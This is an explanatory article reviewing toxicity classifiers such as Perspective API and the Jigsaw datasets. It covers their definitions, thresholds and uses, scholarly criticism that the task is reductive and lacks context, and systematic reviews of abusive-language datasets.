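# Criticism of toxicity detection: how datasets and task definitions oversimplify the problem and neglect its uses

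## What toxicity detection is and where it is used

Toxicity detection is the automatic labelling of text as rude, abusive or hateful. A program called a classifier takes in a comment or message and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Depending on the score, a newspaper may hold the comment for a moderator, a political scientist may add it to a count of uncivil posts, and an AI company may remove the page containing it from a training set.

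The terms in this field overlap considerably. The most common definition of a toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech is narrower and covers attacks on people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. Abusive language is a broader term that covers both, along with harassment and insults. For example, telling a neighbour online that only an idiot would vote for the new bypass is probably toxic, but it is not hate speech.

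### From a definition to a decision

Builders of toxicity classifiers usually choose a definition, collect comments, have people label them, merge the labels, train a classifier and set a threshold. They or their users then act on the result. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) documented this process for personal attacks on English Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and write to one another. Their work is a good example because the most widely used toxicity classifier grew out of it.

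The researchers based their definition on Wikipedia's policy against personal attacks. They asked annotators (the people doing the labelling) whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Annotators could also mark whether the target was the recipient or a third party, or whether the comment only quoted an attack. The researchers tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but, as the researchers acknowledged, it does not guarantee that annotators and Wikipedia's editors mean the same thing by "attack".

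Attacks are rare, which made it hard to collect enough examples for a classifier to learn from. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks. The team therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The combined collection contains attacks at about thirteen times the rate of the random sample.

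At least ten paid crowd workers labelled each comment, after passing a ten-question test. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues considered this in line with similar studies, and noted that they knew little about the 4,053 workers.

The ten judgements then have to be combined into one label, usually by majority vote, which turns seven votes out of ten into "attack". The alternative is to keep the share, 0.7, which distinguishes a comment that divided the annotators from one they all called an attack. Classifiers trained on shares did better in the Wikipedia study, even at predicting the majority's judgement. The choice also changes what a score means. A score of 0.7 from a classifier trained on shares is the predicted fraction of annotators who would call the comment an attack, whereas the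 same score from one trained on majority votes is the probability that most of them would.

The team built the classifier using fairly simple models that work from short strings of characters, which handle misspelt swearing better than whole words do. They gave the models only the text of the comment, leaving out the author's past behaviour and the surrounding conversation, so that outsiders could probe the classifier by typing in examples and other sites could use it. On both of the study's measures, the classifier predicted the verdict of ten annotators better than the pooled judgement of three other annotators did.

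### Precision, recall and the threshold

A score becomes a decision only when somebody picks a threshold, the level above which a comment counts as toxic. Two figures describe how well a threshold works. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. Suppose that a site receives 10,000 comments in a day and that 100 of them are toxic, a prevalence of 1%. With invented counts, three thresholds on the same classifier might give this:

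| Threshold | Toxic and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Toxic but missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 72 | 48 | 28 | 60% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 90 | 360 | 10 | 20% | 90% |

The site cannot tell from the table alone which row to choose. Counting correct decisions does not help much either, because a program that flagged nothing would classify 99% of the comments correctly. That is more than the classifier gets right at 0.4, where it misclassifies 370 comments.

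Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, where precision and recall were both 0.63. At that point false alarms and misses are equal in number, so the estimated share of attacks is about right. This suited their goal of counting attacks, but it would work poorly for a site that deletes comments, since more than a third of the deleted comments would not be attacks.

The false-positive rate at that threshold, meaning the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, was 0.34%. Because harmless comments outnumber attacks by about a hundred to one on Wikipedia, even this low rate produces many false positives. If the same error rates held in a collection where half the comments were attacks, precision would be above 99%. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence of attacks in the data that produced it.

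Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) favours such measures when testing for bias, because the choice of threshold can change the results drastically and some users only want scores to sort by. That seems right for comparing models, but a moderator who must decide what to take down still needs a threshold, and a high AUC, such as the Wikipedia classifier's of about 0.97, may not mean that the classifier works well at that threshold.

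### Perspective API and the Jigsaw datasets

Two of the three researchers behind the Wikipedia study were from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. In 2017 Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free service that scores text sent by other programs. Google explained in the launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, that the scores reflect how similar a comment is to comments that people had called toxic.

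The definition of toxicity at the start of this section is Perspective's, and Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives it in nearly the same words. It combines a manner of speaking with a guess about the effect on a reader. Perspective also scores six other attributes: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Each score is the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment, according to the service's documentation, which a user quoted on the code page of Unitary, a maker of open toxicity classifiers. The scores are not meant to measure severity, so a mild but unmistakable insult can outscore a veiled threat.

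Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective API was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. That December, a new model added ten languages to the service, which now supports eighteen. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. They trained it on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English, taken from comments that clients had submitted for scoring. Clients who had not opted out of storage therefore shaped what later versions learned.

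Jigsaw said in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective's last day of service would be 31 December 2026. It attributed the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offered no direct help with moving to another tool. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have told users of its Perspective plugin to switch to general language models.

The datasets will outlast the service. Jigsaw ran three public competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, and released labelled comments for each:

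- The Toxic Comment Classification Challenge used Wikipedia talk pages, with about 160,000 comments for training and 64,000 for testing. The labels are majority votes, a yes or no for toxicity and for each of five subtypes, as the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, records.
- The Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification contest used about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that some 50 English-language news sites ran between 2015 and 2017. Here each label is the share of annotators who chose it. The annotators did not see the comment to which each one replied, TensorFlow notes. Borkan and colleagues, who introduced the data, put the toxic share at 8%, and annotators also marked which identities 450,000 of the comments mention.
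- The multilingual contest of 2020 returned to Wikipedia. Entrants trained on English comments, and Jigsaw tested them on Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish.

Anyone who trains a model on these collections also adopts Jigsaw's definition. There was no agreed standard to use instead. Lees and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, saw little consensus in the field on how to sample comments, recruit and train annotators, or score a classifier.

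### The uses, and the error that costs most in each

A site can automatically delete or block whatever scores above a threshold. False alarms are usually worse than misses here, because they silence people who did nothing wrong and no moderator is there to notice. A site that works this way needs high precision and has to accept many misses. Credible threats of violence are an exception.

Moderators can also use toxicity scores to decide which comments to review first. A false alarm then wastes perhaps half a minute of a moderator's time, while a missed comment may sit at the bottom of the queue for days, so recall matters more. The New York Times tested an early version of Perspective for this purpose. Its moderators were reading every comment before publication, about 11,000 a day, so the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments, according to Google.

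**Warnings to authors.** Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for a comment system that news sites use, gives a default threshold of 0.8. An author whose comment scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. The new version appears as normal if it scores below 0.8 and otherwise goes to a moderator. AI Business' *Jigsaw says its AI-based comment moderation service now processes 500m requests* mentions a controlled trial with the publisher McClatchy in which 40% of commenters changed their messages. False alarms are again the worse error, since a miss leaves the site no worse off than it would be without the warning. They are less serious than in removal, because a polite person who is wrongly warned can still appeal to a moderator.

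Some sites let readers hide or sort comments by toxicity score. Readers can recover a wrongly hidden comment by turning the filter down, but if the filter misses a comment they wanted to avoid, they find out only by reading it.

Researchers who study public debate run classifiers over millions of posts to see who is abusive, where and when. Individual mistakes hardly matter if they cancel out, but errors that fall more heavily on one of the groups being compared do damage because they look just like a real difference between the groups. Wulczyn and colleagues reported that attacks were six times as common among anonymous comments as among those of registered users. Before relying on such comparisons, they checked the classifier's estimates against human labels within several subgroups, including logged-in and anonymous authors. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues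 (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, across this and other kinds of research.

**Filtering of training text.** Developers of language models use classifiers to score the text they have gathered and discard what is rated toxic. Mistaking a dialect or a subject for abuse is harmful because the model can't learn from the discarded material. The mistake is also hard to spot, since no author is around to complain. Missing a toxic page matters less, because it is one among billions and later training may partly make up for it.

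**Grading of model outputs.** The same developers have language models write text and measure how much of it scores as toxic. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to grade outputs and to remove harmful training data. When developers use the scores to decide whether to release a model, missing toxic text is the most serious error, because it makes the model look safer than it is. When they use the scores to rank models, the main problem is errors that affect one model's style of writing more than another's.

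A classifier can sit between a chatbot and its user and block messages in either direction. OpenAI offers a free one with thirteen fixed categories. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma instead check text against a written policy that the operator supplies with the request, as Hartmann and colleagues describe. Which error is worse depends on who uses the chatbot. Missing an abusive answer is worse on a homework helper for children, but a false alarm is worse on a support line for victims of harassment because it would cut people off for quoting the abuse they received.

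A threshold that suits one of these jobs can be quite wrong for another. When a user asked Unitary which threshold to use, Unitary replied that 0.7 sounded like a good starting point, but that it would vary with the use case and the tolerance for each kind of error. The competition datasets contain no information about use cases or error tolerance.

### The criticism in outline

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a 2022 benchmark, tested language models on the Civil Comments data and used Perspective to grade the text they produced. HELM acknowledged criticism of both toxicity detection and Perspective, and listed three criticisms of the task. The first, which it credited to Díaz and colleagues (2022), is that the study of toxicity is "overly reductive and divorced from use cases". The second is that the standard datasets often lack the context needed for a reliable judgement.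 The third is that what counts as toxic depends on the annotator.

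## The argument that a toxicity score leaves out what makes speech harmful

HELM's first criticism packs a longer argument into a few words. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Whether words do harm depends on who says them, whom they target, who else is listening and what the speaker is trying to do.
2. A classifier that receives only the text of a comment has no information about any of these.
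3. Its score is therefore not a measure of harm.
4. A newspaper, a political scientist and an AI company need to measure different things, so one general score cannot serve them all.

It is easy to defend the claim that harm depends on circumstances, but each of the later steps needs something added to it.

### Insults among drag queens

*Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers at Google Research and DeepMind, uses drag queens' insults to one another as an example of offensive language that does good. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, in which the context cancels the usual effect of impolite words. McKinnon (2017), in *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness*, studied drag queens' backstage talk and interview data. Outsiders could take the insults for real ones, but members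 of the group valued them as a way of "building a thick skin" against hostility from both LGBT and non-LGBT people.

Drag queens trade the same slurs that harassers use against them, and Díaz and colleagues argue that hearing these slurs from friends prepares the queens to hear them from harassers. The insults also bind the group together and mock the social rules that exclude it. If this argument is right, a moderator who deletes such an exchange to protect people removes one of their defenses against harassment.

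The paper distinguishes the person who produces a message, its target, its recipient and anyone else who sees it, to explain how the same words can have opposite effects. One example is a tweet by the drag queen Darienne Lake about someone's appearance on a talent show: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." The person on the show presumably took this as a compliment, but a stranger might not, because Twitter shows remarks meant for friends to people who do not share their conventions. Media scholars call this context collapse.

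The tweet comes from a study by Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021), who ran tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white supremacists through Perspective. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. Both sets of scores look wrong even by Perspective's own definition, since a friendly joke is unlikely to make anyone leave, and a racist tweet is disrespectful to the people it demeans. The study compared selected groups of accounts, so it doesn't give an error rate for Twitter as a whole, but it suggests that swearing can raise the score more than contempt does.

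Díaz and colleagues then compare the drag queens to the Cynics, the ancient Greek philosophers who followed Diogenes. The Cynics wanted people to abandon social convention and live simply, in accordance with nature, and they used insults to attack customs that others followed without thinking. They also trained themselves to bear hardship. Diogenes reportedly rolled over hot sand and, in winter, embraced statues covered with snow. The paper treats the drag queens' thick skin as a later form of this training, though the Cynics sought a virtuous life and drag queens seek solidarity and survival.

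The comparison supports the idea that giving offence can have a purpose beyond hurting someone. It is weaker evidence that the offence is harmless. Cynics insulted people in public to provoke them, and their targets had not agreed to take part, whereas much of the case for leaving drag queens' insults alone is that both sides understand them as play.

### Why recognition and consent are not enough

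Díaz and colleagues reject a rule that would allow offensive language whenever the speaker and the recipient both recognise it as play and agree to it. The rule would need explicit consent as well as recognition because, even within a drag community, a newcomer may mistake a mock insult for malice and some members do not care to join in. But two homophobes who enjoy trading queer slurs with each other would meet both conditions, even though the people they demean are not in the conversation.

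Díaz and colleagues distinguish the two exchanges by what the language is for and what it brings about, which they call its ends. Individual ends concern the people in the exchange and anyone it names, while collective ends concern people who are not addressed but see others talk about their group. The homophobes' banter may harm neither of them but still harm every member of the group who comes across it.

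The paper also gives a sufficient condition for allowing offensive language, "the verifiable absence of harm". No moderator could apply this condition, because nobody can verify that a public tweet hurt no one who saw it. A platform that allowed offensive language only on that ground would have to delete most of the drag queens' tweets too. The paper is persuasive about what a moderator should consider, but it does not give a rule for deciding cases, and Díaz and colleagues say they are not proposing a universal taxonomy.

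### How much the words give away

The wording alone is often enough to make a comment harmful. "I know where you live and I am going to kill you" is a threat in almost any comment section, whoever writes it. Díaz and colleagues similarly concede that antisemitic statements may be harmful even if the recipient takes no offence and no third party reads them, because a message that ranks some groups below others can incite hatred or violence. Whether insults and slurs cause harm depends heavily on the situation, but this is less true of threats and arguments that a group is inferior.

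Text on its own also carries some information about the situation. Lake's tweet contains the words "so proud" and "love seeing you", and a reader who had never heard of drag could tell that it was friendly. A classifier that rated it as hostile would be making poor use of those words. In *Relationality and Offensive Speech*, a follow-up to the earlier paper, Amironesei and Díaz (2023) want to use style as well. They cite evidence that style reliably predicts which community a writer belongs to, whatever the topic. Two people who write alike may well share norms about insults, so a classifier might use similarity in style to tell banter from abuse.

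The drawback is that, to decide what people may say, a site would be guessing their group membership from how they write. Díaz and colleagues had already warned that inferring identity raises ethical and privacy problems. Such guesses are also unreliable because members of a group differ, identities shift between settings, and many accounts are anonymous.

Some cases can't be decided from the text, however good the reader. Amironesei and Díaz use a list of seven factors that Hovy and Yang (2021) drew up for understanding an utterance: the speaker, the receiver, their social relations, the context, social norms, culture and ideology, and the goal of the communication. A reader can learn almost none of these from a reply that consists of a single slur. Milder comments can be just as obscure. To illustrate its toxicity test, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced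 HELM, uses a comment labeled toxic in the Civil Comments data: "Russ Newell please show me where the K12 education has been 'gutted'. Simply preposterous." The reply looks restrained if Newell had just called another commenter a liar, but dismissive if Newell is a teacher who had just described cuts at a local school. The annotators saw no earlier comments, so they could only judge the reply by itself.

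The Wikipedia study is limited evidence for text-only classifiers, because its annotators also judged single comments. The classifier predicted the verdict of ten annotators better than three other annotators did, which shows that a program can reproduce judgements made without context. The study does not show how many of those judgements would change if the annotators knew more. Experiments that show annotators the surrounding conversation have had mixed results, so critics cannot assume that the number is large.

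Wulczyn and colleagues chose to leave context out so that their classifier would be easy to share. A site that hosts a discussion has the rest of the thread and often a record of each author's past behavior. Díaz and colleagues cite work by Mishra and colleagues (2019) in which information about authors improved the detection of racist and sexist tweets. But using this information reduces authors' privacy, and a classifier that needs an author's history is much harder to offer as a free service to everyone.

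### From a concept to a score

A classifier's score might still be a rough measure of harm even if the classifier ignores much of what makes speech harmful. A thermometer doesn't show why a patient is ill, but doctors still find it useful. Using a toxicity score in this way requires a clear account of what it should measure and evidence that it does so. Social scientists have a standard procedure for checking this, which Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied to computer systems.

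Researchers start with a concept, a broad notion that people may understand in conflicting ways. They narrow it to a construct, an explicit definition of what they want to measure, and then devise an operationalisation, a procedure that produces the numbers. For example, a government might define poverty as a household income below 60% of the national median and measure it with a yearly survey. Someone can object to the definition because it ignores savings, or to the survey because it misses people without an address, and a better survey would fix only the second problem.

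Hartmann and colleagues examined Perspective in this way and found problems at both steps. The concept is harmful or disruptive behaviour in online discussion. The construct is Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment, and the operationalisation is the annotators' instructions and labels, the model and the score.

As Díaz and colleagues also observe, the construct does not directly concern injury to anyone. Critics are therefore right that the score does not measure harm, but Jigsaw did not define it as a measure of harm, and the criticism applies more strongly to people who read it that way. The other attributes do not provide such a measure either. Jigsaw gives each a one-sentence definition and does not explain how threats, insults and identity attacks relate to toxicity, or whether the list is complete.

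Hartmann and colleagues also point out that the labels do not match the definition. The definition requires both rudeness and likely departure, whereas the annotation scheme accepted either one. If *R* is the set of rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments and *L* is the set of comments likely to make people leave, the definition covers only comments in both sets (*R* ∩ *L*), while the labels cover comments in at least one (*R* ∪ *L*). Some invented examples show the difference:

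| Comment | Rude | Likely to make people leave | Toxic by the definition | Toxic by the annotation scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger tells a new member that she is too stupid to post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A member calls an old friend an idiot for forgetting a birthday | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A member describes a fatal crash, kindly but in detail, to a group of bereaved parents | No | Yes | No | Yes |
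| A member asks when the new bypass will open | No | No | No | No |

Mock impoliteness belongs in the second row. The annotation scheme counts a drag queen's insult to a friend as toxic, although it doesn't meet the definition because the friend is not going to leave the discussion over it. Some of what Dias Oliva and colleagues found may therefore come from the instructions to annotators, and showing annotators more context would not fix that part.

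The size of the problem depends on how often rude comments do not make people leave a discussion, and how often polite ones do. Annotators could not observe this, so they had to guess how a comment would affect a discussion they were not part of. Díaz and colleagues add that an outsider may guess wrongly even with access to the conversation. Someone who does not know drag queens' customs could read the whole exchange and still expect the insults to end it.

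According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Toxic comments were far rarer in the Civil Comments data and the random Wikipedia sample, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of comments with that score on a particular site are toxic, and the true share may be far lower.

### Whether toxic comments drive people away

Jigsaw's definition includes a prediction about behaviour, and Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that bears on it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) removed toxic content from people's social media feeds, and those people then spent less time on the sites, consumed less content and saw fewer advertisements. Because the researchers removed the content themselves, the result is good evidence that toxic posts had been holding people's attention.

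Two observational studies support the same conclusion. Rathje and colleagues (2021) found that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter. Saveski and colleagues (2021) found that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to have larger, wider and deeper trees of replies. These findings are weaker evidence about cause. For instance, a conversation that has already grown large gives more people the chance to be abusive.

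Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same content can repel some readers and engage others, so its effect is not a property of the text. That seems right, but the evidence does not fully refute Jigsaw's prediction, because spending time on a feed is different from taking part in a discussion. Someone may read an argument for twenty minutes because it is nasty, and decide never to post there. A thread can also gain fifty spectators and lose the one person everybody is insulting. Anyone measuring total activity would count that as a success.

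Departure is also a poor guide to harm because, as Díaz and colleagues point out, people who meet the same slights every day may be hurt but stay in the discussion. If members of marginalised groups have learned to put up with more than others, counting departures will understate the harm to the people who receive the most abuse. Díaz and colleagues still see some merit in Jigsaw's approach, because researchers can at least observe departures. Most labels for offensive language, such as "aggressive" or "misogynous", do not refer to any observable result.

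They also argue that the definition serves those who want to maximise engagement by keeping users from leaving, and may not protect the users themselves. The feed experiment makes this argument harder to defend for large social networks. If removing toxic content reduces time on the site and the number of advertisements seen, a company that cared only about short-term engagement would leave the content up. The argument fits a newspaper's comment section better, since the paper needs readers to come back and contribute. It also fits a social network that plans for the longer term.

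### One score for several jobs

HELM's phrase "overly reductive" fairly summarizes Díaz and colleagues' objection to treating offensiveness as a fixed property of words. The phrase "divorced from use cases" suggests that they accuse researchers of ignoring what classifiers are for, which is only loosely their argument. (HELM's wording fits their paper on offensive speech better than a 2022 paper on documenting crowdsourced annotation, of which Díaz was also first author.) They write about offensiveness and say that they are not focusing on toxicity. They are most interested in how people use language and say less about how classifiers are used, though they suggest that developers should decide which harms they are looking for. They also want platforms to consider when a bystander's offence should count for more than the understanding between the people talking.

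*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh et al., 2022) better supports the claim about uses. It describes six ways of characterising harmful text that designers of tests for language models should consider explicitly, and applies them to Perspective as a case study. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* takes up its point that the norms for machines may differ from those for people, because the effect of words depends on who or what produces them. Lake's tweet was a kind message between friends, but it would be bizarre coming from a bank's chatbot. Training a classifier on reactions to human comments does not teach it that difference.

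*A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) considers an imagined phone keyboard with a built-in detector meant to discourage people from sending toxic messages. After holding design workshops with four groups of stakeholders, the researchers concluded that only certain users were likely to benefit directly, and that others might use the tool to practise avoiding detection or treat a high score as an achievement. This misuse is less of a risk when moderators use scores privately to order a queue, because the people writing the messages never see the scores. The workshops identified possible risks, but they could not show how common the misuse would be because the product was imaginary.

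Different users can share one toxicity score and set their own thresholds if they differ only in how they weigh false alarms against misses. Separate thresholds aren't enough if users disagree about which of two texts is worse, because moving a threshold never changes the order of the scores. For example, a children's game might block friendly swearing, while a political forum might allow swearing but block polite arguments that one race is inferior to another. If the classifier gives the swearing 0.8 and the argument 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 works for the game, but any threshold low enough to catch the argument for the forum would also catch the swearing.

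Perspective's separate attributes partly solve this problem, since the forum could use the identity attack score instead. Hartmann and colleagues observe that later research tended to keep only the toxicity score. Perspective's users are therefore partly to blame for using one score for everything, since others were available.

One could accept all this and still think a rough common measure is better than none. Perspective was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and needed no preparation of the text. Its wide adoption also made studies easier to compare, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge. Going without detection can also cause harm. HELM's account notes that failures of content moderation contributed to atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and that observers have attributed some moderation failures to a lack of moderators who knew the local language and culture. A small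 newspaper that had to choose between a rough score and closing its comments was probably better off with the score.

But this defence of an imperfect score fails if its errors differ between the groups being compared. If a score overrates the toxicity of drag queens' swearing and underrates that of white supremacists' civil prose, using it to compare the two groups is worse than having no measure, because the result will look like evidence for the wrong conclusion.

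### The words "toxic" and "healthy"

Some critics object to the word "toxic" itself. *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises an analysis by Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie of interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups. Facebook gave these moderators no training in what to remove. They used "toxic" for a remark, a person or an entire group. A moderator from Mexico strongly associated the word with masculinity, and another knew it only as a description of romantic relationships. Many relied on experience they could not put into words, and one described posts that "we just know will go bad".

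Gibson and colleagues argue that the word "toxic" makes such judgements sound respectable. The term also suits the platforms, because a company that diagnoses toxicity looks like a doctor rather than one of the causes of the illness. They add that treating toxicity as a scientific quantity makes a social problem look like one that machine learning can solve.

A technical term can still be useful when the public uses the same word loosely. Physicists can use "work" and "force" without trouble because their instruments do not depend on what the public means by those words. A toxicity classifier, however, learns from annotators, who may apply their own sense of "toxic". The interviews were with moderators, not annotators, so they show that the word is imprecise but not how much this affects the labels.

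*NLP as language ideology* (Chronis, 2026) extends the criticism to research in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. Chronis argues that industry writing defines toxicity by contrasting civil, rational speech with unhealthy, emotional speech. The implied ideal speaker debates calmly and uses language mainly to convey information. Chronis finds this assumption in a dataset for "detoxification", the task of rewriting toxic text to remove its toxicity. The focus on preserving information leaves out language that is poetic or expressive, or that marks a social bond. Rewritten this way, Lake's tweet might become "I am proud of this performer", which conveys the same information without the joke.

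Chronis argues that toxicity detection helps to create the category it is supposed to find, and that it may also reinforce exclusionary norms of "white maleness" and encourage online behaviour that profits platforms. The dataset is good evidence that these methods can remove expression. It is weaker evidence for the claims about exclusion and profit, which require knowing what happens to speakers and to revenue. The claim about profit is also hard to reconcile with the finding that people saw fewer advertisements once toxic posts were removed.

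### Defining toxicity as an event

One alternative to treating toxicity as a property of text is to define it by how people relate and interact. Amironesei and Díaz define offensiveness as a property of social relations. Berezin and Crespi (2025) treat toxicity as a property of an event between people, a "socially emergent stress signal". In their Contextual Stress Framework, the same sentence can be toxic in one exchange and harmless in another, depending on the stress it causes. They provide a formal definition and a metric, and report better sensitivity to context on a new dataset. They also accept that text-only detectors capture one component of toxicity, so existing classifiers would still be useful under their proposal.

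This handles the drag queens well, because an insult that would distress a stranger may not distress a friend. It is also a closer measure of harm than whether anyone left. But stress and harm do not always coincide. Fair criticism of someone's work may be very stressful without being abusive, while a thick-skinned person may feel little stress on reading a slur that encourages others to despise the whole group. The two homophobes trading slurs in private also cause each other no stress.

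A site that checks comments before publication also has to predict how readers will react. It can base the prediction on the thread, the author's history and what it knows about its readers. To train a classifier to do this, it would need records of how people in real discussions responded to earlier comments, which strangers' ratings of isolated sentences do not provide.

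## Reviews of the datasets: what they contain and what they were built for

A classifier can only learn distinctions that its training examples contain. Several teams have therefore reviewed the papers that introduce abusive language datasets and recorded where the text came from, which labels annotators could choose, and what the builders hoped to achieve. These reviews are good evidence of what researchers built and documented, but much weaker evidence of how a classifier will behave, because the reviewers did not train any classifiers and a poorly documented dataset may still produce a useful one.

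Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) made the first broad review, *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*. They searched two databases and a preprint server by keyword, went through the proceedings of three workshops on online abuse, and kept the datasets that other researchers could obtain. They counted parts of a dataset separately if they were in different languages or from different platforms. Their preprint covers 50 datasets, all from 2016 to 2019. The journal version, *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, covers 63, so the preprint's counts do not exactly match it.

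### One label for very different comments

The most common labelling scheme among the datasets in the preprint was binary, with each comment marked as abusive or not. Vidgen and Derczynski call this arguably the least useful scheme, because abuse ranges from threats against a whole group to dismissing someone's experience of prejudice. Putting both under one label makes the category harder to learn, since the examples have so little in common. Even if a classifier learns it, a moderator can't see from the label which kind of abuse was found, though a threat may need a call to the police and a dismissive remark may need no action.

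More detailed schemes work only if annotators can tell the categories apart consistently and each category has enough examples. A collection of 2,000 comments, 700 of them abusive, would average only 70 examples for each of ten kinds of abuse.

Later datasets have more elaborate labels. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets in 36 languages. They took most of them from an online catalogue that Vidgen and Derczynski had started, and searched Google Scholar for papers from 2023 onwards. These were the main schemes:

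| Scheme | What the annotator decides | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Whether the comment is abusive | 34 |
| Multi-class | Which one of several categories fits | 24 |
| Multi-label | Which categories fit, with more than one allowed | 4 |
| Hierarchical | A general question first, then narrower ones | 54 |
| Parallel | Several separate questions, for example about the target and the kind of hostility | 7 |

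Of the 54 hierarchies, 43 still open with a yes-or-no question. Together with the purely binary datasets, that makes 77 of 135 datasets in which annotators must first decide whether a comment is abusive at all. If they wrongly answer no, nobody records what kind of abuse it was.

A binary label can be reasonable for a filter that only blocks or allows messages, since its owner may not need finer categories in the output. But the owner still needs the filter to block the right messages, and a dataset with finer labels makes it possible to change which kinds it blocks. For example, a forum that permits swearing could ignore the obscenity label in Jigsaw's first competition dataset and train on threats and identity attacks instead.

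### Single posts, mostly from Twitter

Of the 50 datasets in the preprint, 49 label single posts and one labels users. Only two publications indicated that annotators saw the full conversation when they judged a post.

Some abuse can't be seen in a single message. Vidgen and Derczynski note that people who study cyberbullying want to know whether an attack is a one-off or part of a pattern, and whether the two people know each other offline. Someone might send "Good morning, lovely coat today" to a former partner every day after being asked to stop. A stranger would not label any one of these messages abusive, and a classifier trained on single messages could not learn that the series is harassment.

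Twitter supplied 27 of the 50 datasets. Facebook and Wikipedia came next with three each, and all three Wikipedia datasets came from one publication. Researchers used Twitter mainly because its interface let them download posts easily. Larger reviews found much the same share. For *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews, and searched three academic databases for papers published up to March 2022. They kept 341 of the 2,533 papers they screened, and these introduced 492 datasets. Twitter was a source for 55% of those datasets, and for 70 of the 135 in *Web(er) of Hate*. The reviews overlap, so they do not confirm one another independently, but the result evidently does not depend on one search method.

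Datasets of tweets may be a poor fit for a newspaper that wants to moderate its comment section. Tweets are short, and Twitter's users differ from the general population (in Britain they are younger, wealthier and better educated). Platforms also differ in what they tolerate, so a dataset from one may lack the kinds of abuse common on another.

Some dataset builders said they wanted to help remove illegal content, such as direct threats of violence. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that most of the abuse in the datasets is not illegal, because Twitter and other large platforms had usually deleted the illegal posts before researchers could collect them. A classifier meant to catch such posts would therefore have few of them in its training data.

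English was the most common language in the preprint, with 20 datasets. Arabic and Italian had five each, French had one, and Dutch and Danish had none. Vidgen and Derczynski searched with English terms, which probably exaggerated the imbalance. In Yu and colleagues' review, 61% of the datasets were in English, although the collection spans 49 languages and researchers in 59 countries contributed to it.

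Reviewers disagree about whether the share of datasets in English is falling. Yu and colleagues found that almost every dataset before 2017 was in English, and that researchers have since produced many more in other languages. Wang, Caines and Hutchings found no such fall and suggest that differences in search methods may explain the disagreement. Someone moderating a forum in Danish still has far fewer datasets to choose from than an English-language moderator.

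### Missing instructions and unknown annotators

Users can't know what a label means without knowing what the annotators were told. Vidgen and Derczynski found detailed guidelines for only 15 of the 50 datasets, and these came from nine publications. Another 14 datasets had a brief summary and 21 had nothing. People running a site that allows swearing can't tell from the label "abusive" alone whether annotators applied it to every comment containing an obscenity.

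Information about the annotators was just as scarce. The papers gave no details for 23 datasets, very limited details for 17, such as whether the annotators were native speakers, and fuller details for ten. No dataset came with systematic information about whether its annotators had suffered online abuse.

Academic experts labelled 22 of the datasets, but "expert" could mean a researcher with a doctorate in the study of prejudice or an undergraduate with a little training. Vidgen and Derczynski worry in particular that specialists in language technology, who know which content is hard to classify automatically, such as jokes and veiled insults, might unconsciously label it as harmless.

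Professional moderators labelled only three datasets. Vidgen and Derczynski see drawbacks in using moderators' labels, because moderators decide whether to remove a comment, may have a fairly high threshold for abuse and may not record what kind of abuse it is. These drawbacks matter to a political scientist, but a label that records what a moderator would remove is close to ideal for a site that wants to help its moderators.

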